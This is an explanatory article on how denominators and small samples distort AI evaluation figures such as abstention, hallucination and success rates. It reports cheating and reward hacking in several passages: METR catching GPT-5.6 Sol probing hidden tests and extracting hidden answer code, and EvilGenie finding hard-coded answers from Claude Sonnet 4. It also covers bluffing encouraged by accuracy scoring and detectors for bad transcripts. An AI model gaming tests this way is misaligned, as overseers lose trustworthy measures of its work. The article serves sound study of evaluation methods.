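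The same bounds can make a published ranking uncertain. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was valid. The small open model Qwen3-8B abstained in 89.0% of eligible replies, second among nine models and just ahead of GPT-5 at 88.4%. But only 76.9% of its replies were eligible. The lower bound is therefore 68.4% of all replies (89.0% of 76.9%), and adding the ineligible 23.1% gives an upper bound of 91.5%. If the other eight models' rates stand as published, Qwen3-8B could rank anywhere from first to eighth. Kim and Jung advise reading Qwen3-8B's rates together with their data on reply quality.

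Some evaluators count refusals as failures. *MANAGERBENCH* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) puts a model in the role of a manager who must choose between an action that meets its goal but harms people and a safe action that falls short of the goal. A refusal is marked wrong because a safe option was always available. The harm-avoidance rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picked the safe option, so a model that refused every question would score 0% even though it never chose a harmful action.

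Simhi and colleagues report that most models followed the answer format in at least 95% of cases, so invalid answers have only a small effect. They name one exception, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with limited reasoning, and recommend treating its results with caution.

The treatment of missing answers reversed a ranking in a benchmark of questions about language and literature. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) compared the Instruct and Reasoning versions of the same 14-billion-parameter Mistral model on rewordings of 222 questions. The Reasoning version returned no readable answer in 757 of 2,131 cases (35.5%).

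| Treatment of unreadable answers | Reasoning | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Score zero (222 questions) | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Left out (199 questions) | 29.8% | 28.3% |

The scores are percentages of the maximum marks, and another AI model graded the answers. Instruct leads by 8.6 percentage points when unreadable answers are counted, but Reasoning leads by 1.5 when they are left out. Leaving them out removed 23 questions entirely, because Reasoning gave no readable answer to any version of them, so the researchers rescored Instruct on the remaining 199.

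The unreadable records contained only numerical codes for pieces of text, which looks more like a software fault than a failure to understand *Othello*. If so, the zeros understate Reasoning's ability. In a separate run on the original wordings, none of Reasoning's answers were blank, and human graders scored Reasoning at 29.7% and Instruct at 34.9% on the same 222 questions. The two runs used different graders and settings, so this result isn't decisive, but it gives little support to the idea that Reasoning was better and lost marks only because output was missing.

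Foster and colleagues also recalculated the human scores for all 17 models on the 187 questions that every model had answered. No score moved by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight places stayed the same. Using only shared questions gives every model the same denominator, but a question that one model left blank is then dropped for all the others, including those that answered it well. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 64.4% to 63.4% as a result.

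### When a model cheats

Cheating attempts are the hardest cases to classify, because the automatic grader records a success but the evaluators know that the model didn't do the task as intended. One published result changed more than twentyfold depending on how such attempts were treated.

The result comes from METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which METR predicts that a model will succeed half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes.

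METR first pays experts to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. (It uses the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of a few very slow people.) The model then makes six independent attempts at each task. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% for very short tasks to near 0% for very long ones. One way to write such a curve is:

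p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t hours, b controls how steeply p falls as t increases, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. With h = 2 hours and b = 1, p is 67% for one-hour tasks and 20% for eight-hour tasks.

In 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

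| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The range of estimates is wide enough to change how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6. At 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks, it would be far ahead of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR had measured at 16 hours or more.

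The middle row is a doubtful compromise because the upper end of its interval is more than five years of full-time work. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several long tasks. Those tasks matter most to the estimate because the horizon is the task length at which success falls to one half, and a strong model succeeds on nearly all the short ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of the full set of 228 tasks take 16 hours or more.

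Short tasks alone give a poor estimate of a model's time horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of one-hour tasks and 85% of four-hour tasks, and the data include no longer tasks. The logistic curve through those two points crosses 50% at about 29 hours. If the model instead succeeds on 90% of the four-hour tasks, the curve crosses 50% at about 236 hours. A handful of attempts could produce that five-point difference, which multiplies the horizon by eight. A few results on 20-hour tasks, from attempts without cheating, would help distinguish the two curves.

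Counting cheating as failure avoids this problem and is the most defensible of the three rules, but the resulting 11.3 hours can still understate or overstate what the model is capable of. It can be too low because a model that found a shortcut might have been able to do the task properly. It can be too high because any cheating that METR missed still counts as success. METR searches for suspicious runs with AI models, with keywords and by hand, and several people then review the runs it finds, but no such search catches everything. The figure therefore isn't a strict lower bound, unlike S/N for missing cases, which assumes that the recorded successes are genuine. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

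Counting the cheating as success is hard to defend in a measure of software skill. Finding a hidden answer may take ingenuity, but it doesn't show that the model could do several weeks of engineering. The resulting estimate of 270 hours is also far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

METR concluded that none of the three figures was a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, because the result depended so heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. To assess risk, it turned to other evidence. Benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI progress both suggested that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models, so METR judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. That judgement seems reasonable, though it rests more on the trend and OpenAI's numbers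 than on METR's own test.

### Analysing cases as assigned

Medical researchers usually handle the same problem with intention-to-treat analysis. They randomly assign patients to a treatment or comparison group, then count each patient in the group they were assigned to, even if the patient stopped taking the drug or never started.

For example, suppose a drug has no effect on recovery, and the drug and control groups each have 100 patients, 30 of them frail. Frail patients recover 20% of the time and the others 60%, so 48 patients recover in each group. Because of side effects, 20 of the frail patients stop taking the drug. If the researchers drop those 20, of whom 4 recovered, the drug group's recovery rate becomes 44 of 80, or 55%, and the drug appears to raise recovery by seven percentage points. Random assignment had made the groups alike, but dropping patients for something that happened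 afterwards left the drug group with a smaller share of frail patients. Analysing all patients in the groups they were assigned to gives the correct result, 48% in both.

This method estimates only the effect of prescribing the drug, which can be smaller than the effect of taking it. It also needs an outcome for every patient. When researchers lose track of patients, they must make assumptions about the missing outcomes. Careful researchers report how far the result changes under pessimistic assumptions, much like the bounds above.

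The equivalent for an AI evaluation is to fix the list of tasks in advance, give every model the whole list, and keep every task in each model's denominator. A refusal, an unreadable reply or a run that hits the time limit then counts as an outcome of giving that task to that model. The resulting rate is usually the right one for someone deciding which model to deploy.

Leaving a case out is justified when the problem has nothing to do with the model or its answer, and when the evaluators leave it out for every model they compare. A task whose known correct solution fails the tests meets the first condition, as does a run interrupted by a power cut. Exclusion is doubtful when an apparent equipment failure depends on what the model did. An agent that writes enormous files may crash the test computer more often than one that doesn't, and long tasks have more time in which to crash. Excluding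 these crashes as "infrastructure failures" would then raise the score by removing hard tasks or failures the agent caused.

Unlike doctors, AI evaluators can repeat a case. METR restarts runs when its equipment breaks, and if the equipment was at fault, a new attempt is better than any assumption about the lost one. But if the model caused the crash, the restart gives it a second try at a task it had failed, and a success rate meant to count single attempts becomes partly a pass@2 rate.

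## Rates within a subset: hallucination, reward hacking and flagged cases

Evaluators sometimes leave cases out because their question concerns only part of the log. Similarly, to find out how dangerous an operation is, a hospital divides the deaths among patients who had it by the number of those patients and ignores everyone else on the ward. A rate computed only within a subset is called a conditional rate. When people repeat the number without the condition, it looks like a rate over all cases.

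### Three denominators for the same wrong answers

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement from a language model. One common test for hallucination is SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand factual questions with short answers. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), from OpenAI, gives SimpleQA results for two small OpenAI models, gpt-5-thinking-mini and the older o4-mini. Each wrong-answer rate below can be calculated from the first three rows.

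| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 26 / 100 = 26% | 75 / 100 = 75% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 26 / 48 = 54% | 75 / 99 = 76% |
| Wrong, out of questions not answered correctly | 26 / 78 = 33% | 75 / 76 = 99% |

The rate out of all questions is useful to someone about to ask the model a hundred such questions, but someone who already has an answer needs the rate out of attempts, because the questions the model declined are no longer relevant. A developer who wants to know whether the model admits ignorance needs the last row, and by that measure o4-mini almost never does.

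The choice of denominator also changes how much better gpt-5-thinking-mini looks than o4-mini. Its error rate is about a third of o4-mini's in the first and last of these calculations, but about seven tenths of o4-mini's among attempted questions. Although gpt-5-thinking-mini declines half the test, it is wrong more often than right when it answers.

In that table, OpenAI treats the hallucination rate as the share of all questions the model answered incorrectly. The *o3 and o4-mini system card* says SimpleQA measures accuracy on attempted answers, and describes the hallucination rate as "checking how often the model hallucinated", which could mean any of the three.

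On plain accuracy, o4-mini scores 24% and its successor 22%. Out of every hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more, for a net 2 more right answers and 49 more wrong ones. Accuracy does not penalize the extra wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind OpenAI's post, argues that this kind of scoring encourages models to bluff. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing, a guess can only help. A model that always guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical model that says it doesn't know.

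If each wrong answer loses a point, a guess with probability q of being right is worth q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score only when q is above 50%. Under this rule, gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4 on SimpleQA and o4-mini scores −51.

### A hallucination rate of 69%

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, uses the same one-point deduction in its own benchmark. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The model has no search tools, and the instructions tell it to answer only if it is confident. Another AI model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. ("25" is partially correct if the question asked for one decimal place and the answer is 24.8.) The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong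 answers among the questions not answered correctly:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current 3,000-question version, puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 first for accuracy, at 68%. The model's net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, is 46. It was therefore wrong on 68 − 46 = 22% of all questions. It failed to answer 32% correctly, so its hallucination rate is 22/32, or about 69%. (The published figures are rounded, so the exact rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 73%.)

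The most accurate model on the list thus has a hallucination rate that sounds very bad. The share of all questions a model answers wrongly is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it does not answer correctly. For comparison, an invented model with an accuracy of 20% and a hallucination rate of 30% would answer 30% × 80% = 24% of all questions wrongly.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Invented model |
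|---|---|---|
| Right, out of all questions | 68% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 30% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, out of answers that were either right or wrong | 24% | 55% |

The invented model has less than half of Fable's hallucination rate, yet it gives slightly more wrong answers and far fewer right ones.

Real models can differ in the same way. On the original questions, Jackson and colleagues measured Claude 4.5 Haiku at 16% accuracy with a 26% hallucination rate, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. In September, before the new version came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported 67.2% accuracy and a 72.6% hallucination rate for Fable 5.1, so it was wrong on about 24%. The two models gave nearly the same number of wrong answers, but Fable gave about four times as many right ones.

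The hallucination rate works well as a narrower measure of how often a model gives a false answer instead of holding back when it can't produce the right one. That matters for a system that can look things up, since a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can run a search. Jackson and colleagues suggest this use for Claude 4.5 Haiku.

The 69% figure is easy to misquote. Fable made things up on 22% of all questions, and about 24% of its answers were wrong, so it is false to say that "Fable makes things up 69% of the time" or that "69% of Fable's answers are wrong." The publisher, Artificial Analysis, describes the 72.6% slightly inaccurately, as the share of questions the model attempted among those it did not answer correctly. Fable attempted 93.4% of all questions and got 67.2% right, so that share would be 26.2/32.8, or 80%. The difference is presumably due to partially correct answers,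 which count as attempts but not as hallucinations.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the current list, at 4%. It therefore answered no more than about 4% of all questions wrongly, but the rate doesn't show how many it got right. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%. Its net score would also be 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in their original test.

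Accuracy and the hallucination rate are much more useful together. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon leads the current list on net score, with 54, and has a hallucination rate of 11%. Those two numbers imply an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on about 5% of all questions. Per hundred questions, Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers than Fable and 17 fewer wrong ones. If a false answer would do serious harm, as in a legal brief, Carbon is the better choice. Fable may be better if somebody checks every answer.

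### How learning can raise the rate

A hallucination rate that divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly can rise as accuracy improves, even if the model makes no more mistakes, because the denominator shrinks. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and declines the other 60. Its hallucination rate is 20/80, or 25%. A new version correctly answers 50 of the questions the old one declined and does the same as before on the rest. It now gets 70 right and 20 wrong and declines 10, so its rate is 20/30, or 67%.

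If the new version had instead learned the answers to the 20 questions that the old one got wrong, its rate would have fallen to zero. A change in the rate therefore depends on which questions the model has learned to answer, as well as on how often it guesses when it doesn't know.

Both causes seem to have contributed when Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with Fable 5.1. On the original questions, accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2% and the hallucination rate rose nine points, from 63.6% to 72.6%. Wrong answers as a share of all questions rose much less, from 22.0% to 23.8%. If that share had stayed at 22.0%, the smaller denominator alone would have raised the hallucination rate to 67.1%, which is about 3.5 of the nine points. The extra right and wrong answers cancelled out in the net score, on which Artificial Analysis found the two models level.

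Because each model has its own denominator, a single wrong answer also affects each model's rate differently. In the current version, Fable failed to answer about 960 of the 3,000 questions correctly, while a model with 20% accuracy would have failed on 2,400. Replacing one wrong answer with "I don't know" lowers Fable's rate by 1/960 and the weaker model's by 1/2,400. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the company's main index of AI models, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. The same replacement therefore raises Fable's index score two and a half times as much as the weaker model's.

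### Reward hacking among programs that pass

Reward hacking means earning credit on a test without doing the work the test is supposed to check. For instance, a programming agent might write the expected outputs into its program so that the program passes without solving the problem.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) adapts 154 hard programming problems to study this behaviour. It hides 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, and lets the agent read and run the rest. A program that passes all the visible tests but fails a hidden one is suspicious, because it may contain memorised answers.

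Anthropic used a similar method on its own problems. Gabor and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's published results, Claude Sonnet 4 failed the hidden tests 5% of the time and triggered an automatic reward-hacking classifier 14% of the time. They could not work out what the 5% is a percentage of. It might be a percentage of all tasks, counting those where a program passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones, or a percentage of only the tasks where a program passed the visible tests.

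Their own results for the same model show how much this matters. On the 145 problems whose tests were sound, the published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Claude Sonnet 4's program | Passed all tests | Passed visible tests only | Failed a visible test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate attempt | 61 | 2 | 49 | 112 |
| Reward hack | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Heuristic shortcut | 3 | 3 | 24 | 30 |
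| Total | 64 | 6 | 75 | 145 |

(A heuristic shortcut is a program that works for some inputs but isn't a general solution, such as one that solves small cases properly and returns zero for all large ones.)

Six of the 145 programs passed only the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues report this as 4.2% of all programs and 8.7% of the 70 that passed the visible tests. (The counts yield 4.1% and 8.6%, so the researchers probably added rounded percentages.) A reader can't tell which of these rates to compare with Anthropic's 5%. If Anthropic's figure is a share of all tasks, the two studies nearly agree. If it is a share of tasks that passed the visible tests, Sonnet 4's rate was about 70% higher on EvilGenie. Neither comparison is strong, because the EvilGenie figure is based on only six programs and the two studies used different problems.

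Narrowing the denominator doubled this rate because all six programs are in the subset. The rate of confirmed reward hacks fell, from 3 of 145 (2.1%) to 1 of 70 (1.4%). Claude's program contained hard-coded answers in all three cases, but two of the three programs still failed the visible tests, so a study of only the passing programs would have missed them.

Of the six suspicious programs, two were legitimate attempts that used an inefficient algorithm, three were heuristic shortcuts, and one was a reward hack.

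The numerator of Anthropic's 14% is also unclear, because Gabor and colleagues couldn't establish which definition of reward hacking Anthropic had used. When they had GPT-5 judge Claude Sonnet 4's programs, it classed 4.5% as strict reward hacking, or 25.3% if heuristic shortcuts count, and the 14% lies between the two. Those two percentages match 7 and 39 of all 154 programs, including the programs for nine problems whose tests rejected some valid answers. Claude hard-coded answers on three of those nine problems, so its confirmed reward-hacking rate is 33% on them, compared with 2.1% on the other problems and 3.9% overall.

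### When most flagged transcripts are harmless

People often confuse the share of bad cases that a classifier flags with the share of flagged cases that are bad. Both rates have the same numerator, but their denominators can be very different sizes.

Suppose a company scans 1,000,000 transcripts of its model, and the model did something seriously wrong in 100 of them. The company's detector flags 90% of the bad transcripts and 1% of the harmless ones.

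| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

The detector catches 90% of the bad transcripts, but only 90 of the 10,089 transcripts it flags (0.9%) are bad. Harmless transcripts are so common that the 1% flagged by mistake far outnumber the bad ones it catches. Anyone who takes "the detector is 90% accurate" to mean that a flagged transcript has a 90% chance of being bad has confused that chance with the share of bad transcripts that get flagged, and overstates it by a factor of a hundred.

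A test on a convenient sample can make a detector's flags look more reliable than they are in real use. If a company tests a detector on 500 bad transcripts and 500 harmless ones, and it flags 450 of the bad ones and 5 of the harmless ones, then 98.9% of the flagged transcripts are bad. The 90% detection rate and 1% false positive rate may carry over to real use if the transcripts are of similar kinds, but the 98.9% will not, because the ratio of bad to harmless transcripts will differ.

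The detector is still useful. People can read 10,089 transcripts instead of a million, and one in every 112 will be bad, compared with one in every 10,000 overall. But the detector shouldn't suspend accounts or shut down agents by itself. For half of the flagged transcripts to be bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

Most real evaluations involve less extreme numbers, but the effect can still be large. Gabor and colleagues cite METR's finding that GPT-5 hacked its reward in 18 of 789 runs, and say that METR's judge missed 16.7% of hacks and had a false-positive rate of 4.6%. If both error rates apply to those 789 runs, the judge caught 15 hacks and raised about 35 false alarms, so about 30% of the flagged runs were real hacks. On EvilGenie, GPT-5 as a judge missed the same share of hacks but wrongly flagged only 1% of the other programs. Twelve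 of the 308 programs were real hacks, so roughly three-quarters of its flags were correct.

The share of all transcripts that a detector flags is an even poorer guide to how often a model misbehaves. In the example, the detector flags 1.009% of the million transcripts, and it would have flagged 1.000% if none had been bad. The company could not distinguish these cases by the flag rate alone unless it knew the detector's false-alarm rate to within a hundredth of a percentage point. A better method would be to have people read a random 1,000 of the flagged transcripts, where they should find about nine bad ones.

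## From counts to percentages: small numbers and their uncertainty

Even with the right denominator, a rate based on a few cases can be far from the true rate. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. An early checkpoint (a saved version) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

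A checkpoint that succeeds in three of ten attempts scores 30%, the same as one that succeeds in 300 of 1,000, but ten attempts give a much less precise estimate of the true success rate. If the checkpoint's true rate were 50%, it would still get three or fewer successes in ten attempts 17% of the time. If the true rate were 15%, it would get three or more 18% of the time. With 1,000 attempts, neither rate would produce anything close to 300 successes.

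### The usual interval and where it breaks

For a measured rate p̂ from n cases, the most common 95% confidence interval is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

The square root is the standard error, which measures how much the rate would typically vary if the evaluators repeated the whole test. With many cases, those repeated results would follow a bell-shaped normal curve, with 95% of them within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Statisticians therefore call this the normal approximation. For 3 of 10, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 10) = 14.5 percentage points, and the interval runs from 1.6% to 58.4%. For 300 of 1,000, it runs from 27.2% to 32.8%.

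If a model fails all ten attempts, p̂ and the standard error are both 0, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, that interval would mean that ten failures prove the model can never succeed. The interval also has zero width when the model succeeds on all ten. One success in ten gives an interval from −8.6% to 28.6%, which includes impossible rates. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows both faults in results from a real 20-question test of how well models use software tools.

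The trouble is that the formula calculates the standard error as if the measured rate were the true one. The Wilson interval instead includes every possible true rate p for which the measured rate would be within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from p itself. Solving that condition for p gives, with z = 1.96:

centre = (p̂ + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)

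For 3 of 10, z²/n is 0.384, so the centre is (0.3 + 0.192) / 1.384 = 35.6%. The half-width is 24.8 points, and the interval runs from 10.8% to 60.3%. The centre lies between the measured 30% and 50%, and it gets closer to the measured percentage as n grows.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, which describes how plausible each true rate was before the test. Bowyer and colleagues use a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the plausibility of a true rate p is proportional to p^s × (1 − p)^f, which is a Beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1. Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the distribution is Beta(4, 8) and the interval is 10.9% to 61.0%.

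| Result | Normal approximation | Wilson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0.2% to 28.5% |
| 3 of 10 | 1.6% to 58.4% | 10.8% to 60.3% | 10.9% to 61.0% |
| 6 of 10 | 29.6% to 90.4% | 31.3% to 83.2% | 30.8% to 83.3% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27.2% to 32.8% | 27.2% to 32.9% | 27.2% to 32.9% |

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals are nearly the same here, but "95%" means something different for each. Over many tests, about 95% of Wilson intervals would contain the true rate. The Bayesian interval has a 95% probability of containing the true rate in this test, provided one accepts the prior.

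### Three in ten against six in ten

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts. This is twice the earlier checkpoint's observed success rate, but 10 attempts are too few to establish that the underlying rate doubled.

The Wilson intervals, about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%, overlap widely, but overlap alone doesn't settle whether the checkpoints differ. A more direct check is to suppose that they were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts. The successes would then split 3 to 6, or more unevenly, 37% of the time. With uniform priors for both checkpoints, a Bayesian calculation gives a 90% probability that the newer one has the higher true rate. That sounds more favourable, though both results reflect the same modest evidence. The newer checkpoint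 is probably better at this attack, but the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

Other results make the improvement more believable. The early checkpoint could not complete AISI's second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", but the newer one completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* also calls the newer checkpoint much stronger, although that judgement seems to draw partly on AISI's tests.

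One success is enough to show that a model can complete the attack under the test conditions, so 3 successes in 10 attempts are enough to support AISI's statement that Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. Rankings are much more sensitive to small changes in the counts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI's later post gives 3 of 10. That one additional success raises the rate by ten percentage points and moves GPT-5.5 from a narrow second place to a tie with the early Mythos checkpoint.

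AISI would need about 42 attempts with each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between success rates of 30% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), which is probably why AISI stopped at ten.

A 30-point gap can be uncertain even with more cases. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had access to (7 problems) and 55% of the 20 that Epoch had held back (11 problems). Epoch did not find the difference statistically significant. If the 18 successes had fallen at random among the 48 problems, a split at least this unlikely would occur 7% of the time.

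### Testing the intervals themselves

In a simulation the true rate is known, so researchers can check how often a 95% interval contains it, which is called the interval's coverage. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random from 0% to 100%. For each rate they generated 200 sets of right and wrong answers at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They repeated the exercise five times.

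With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse with fewer questions. Direct calculation gives about 77% for ten questions in this set-up, where all true rates are equally likely. The eleven possible scores are then equally likely too, and two of them, 0 and 10, produce a zero-width interval that is bound to miss the true rate. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to the intended coverage at every sample size.

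The simulation favors the Bayesian interval because Bowyer and colleagues drew the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the method assumes. When they tried true rates that were mostly high or mostly low, the Bayesian interval's coverage was still generally at least as good as the normal approximation's, and often better. For a single pass rate, they recommend either the Wilson or the Bayesian interval over the "exact" Clopper–Pearson interval, which guarantees at least 95% coverage but is wider than necessary.

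*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) reports tests of many more methods on samples of fewer than 100 cases. Some samples were synthetic, with deliberately awkward distributions, and others were random subsets of real results from large benchmarks. Arawjo also recommends Wilson for pass/fail scores, and this agreement is useful because it doesn't depend on the uniform distribution in the earlier simulation.

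Both studies warn against the bootstrap, a popular method that redraws cases at random from the observed results thousands of times and records how much the rate varies. Arawjo found that bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow in samples below 100. At the ends of the scale, the rate doesn't vary at all, because any redraw from ten failures is another ten failures.

Arawjo's free software, *evalstats*, automatically chooses a suitable method but doesn't report any statistics for fewer than 15 cases, so it would report none for AISI's ten attempts. That cutoff seems too strict for a single rate, because an interval of 11% to 60% is enough to show readers how uncertain the rate is.

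There is still a reasonable case for the normal approximation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposed it as part of a general statistical approach to language model evaluations, when few of them had error bars. It is easy to compute on a calculator and extends easily to related questions and to differences between models. It is also nearly right in large samples. If the 200 spreadsheet attempts from the invented log were independent, the interval for 102 successes would be 44.1% to 57.9% by the normal approximation and 44.1% to 57.8% by Wilson.

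Bowyer and colleagues accept that the normal approximation works when its assumptions hold, but they object that nobody can say in advance how many cases are enough, and that better methods are just as easy to run in software. The score matters as well as the number of cases. With 198 successes in 200 attempts, the normal approximation gives an interval of 97.6% to 100.4%, because the sample contains only two failures. The Wilson interval is 96.4% to 99.7%. The choice hardly matters for a benchmark with thousands of questions and a score near 60%, but Wilson is the safer default for scores near 0% or 100%.

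### When nothing went wrong

Safety tests often end with no failures at all, and there is a simple upper limit for the true failure rate. If that rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a model has no failures in n trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its true failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. The approximation works well because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

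| Cases with no failures | Exact 95% limit | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 0.3% |

(For ten cases the exact limit is a little below the Wilson interval's upper end of 27.8%, mainly because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on one side.)

Ten attempts without a failure are compatible with a model that fails one time in four. To support a claim of "less than one in a thousand", a company would need about 3,000 independent cases without a failure.

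The limit also applies when a system has zero successes. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 unsolved mathematical problems, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%), and the other four systems solved none. For each of those four, the upper limit is 4.3%, which is higher than Astra's measured score. The limit applies only to problems like these 68. Bloom chose them from 652 open problems for their interest and difficulty, so the systems might do better on a random selection.

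### Why repeated attempts are not independent cases

All these formulas assume independent cases, but repeated attempts at one task are usually not independent. A model that has solved a task four times will probably solve it a fifth time, so the fifth attempt adds little information. Even a thousand successes on one easy task are almost no evidence of how the model will do on a different task.

The spreadsheet log has 200 attempts but only 40 tasks. The model solved 12 tasks every time and 10 never. Treating the attempts as independent gives 51% plus or minus 7 points. Miller suggests a clustered standard error, which allows for results within a task tending to agree. With N attempts in total, m attempts per task and s successes on a given task, it is:

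SE = (1/N) × √(sum over tasks of (s − m × p̂)²)

The expected number of successes per task is 5 × 0.51 = 2.55. A task solved all five times adds 2.45² = 6.0 to the sum of squared deviations, and a task never solved adds 2.55² = 6.5. The 22 tasks with all successes or all failures therefore contribute about 137. The 18 mixed tasks add between 5 and 41, depending on how their 42 successes are spread. The standard error is between 6.0 and 6.7 percentage points, and the interval is plus or minus 12 or 13 points. The 200 attempts give about as much precision as 60 independent ones.

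The clustered standard error is also a large-sample method. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with grouped questions, neither it nor the plain standard error gave correct coverage when there were few questions. Only a Bayesian model that let the success rate vary between groups gave correct coverage at every sample size.

The original margin of 7 points is wrong both for spreadsheet repair in general, where the margin is 12 or 13 points, and for these 40 tasks alone, where it is 4 or 5. The margin for the 40 tasks is smaller because only the 18 with mixed results show any variation between attempts. It is slightly too narrow, since a task with five identical results could still give a different result on a sixth attempt.

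The same issue applies to AISI's ten attempts. The interval from 11% to 60% is for the success rate on "The Last Ones", which is a single network. More attempts on it would not enlarge AISI's sample of corporate networks.

AISI's study of how long a cyber task models can complete accounts for this grouping by resampling tasks as well as attempts when it computes uncertainty. But only six of the tasks take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. Even if those six were a random sample of long tasks, the model could still be unable to solve up to 39% of such tasks, according to the zero-failure limit. Repeating the same six tasks would not lower that limit.

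### Checking a percentage against a whole number

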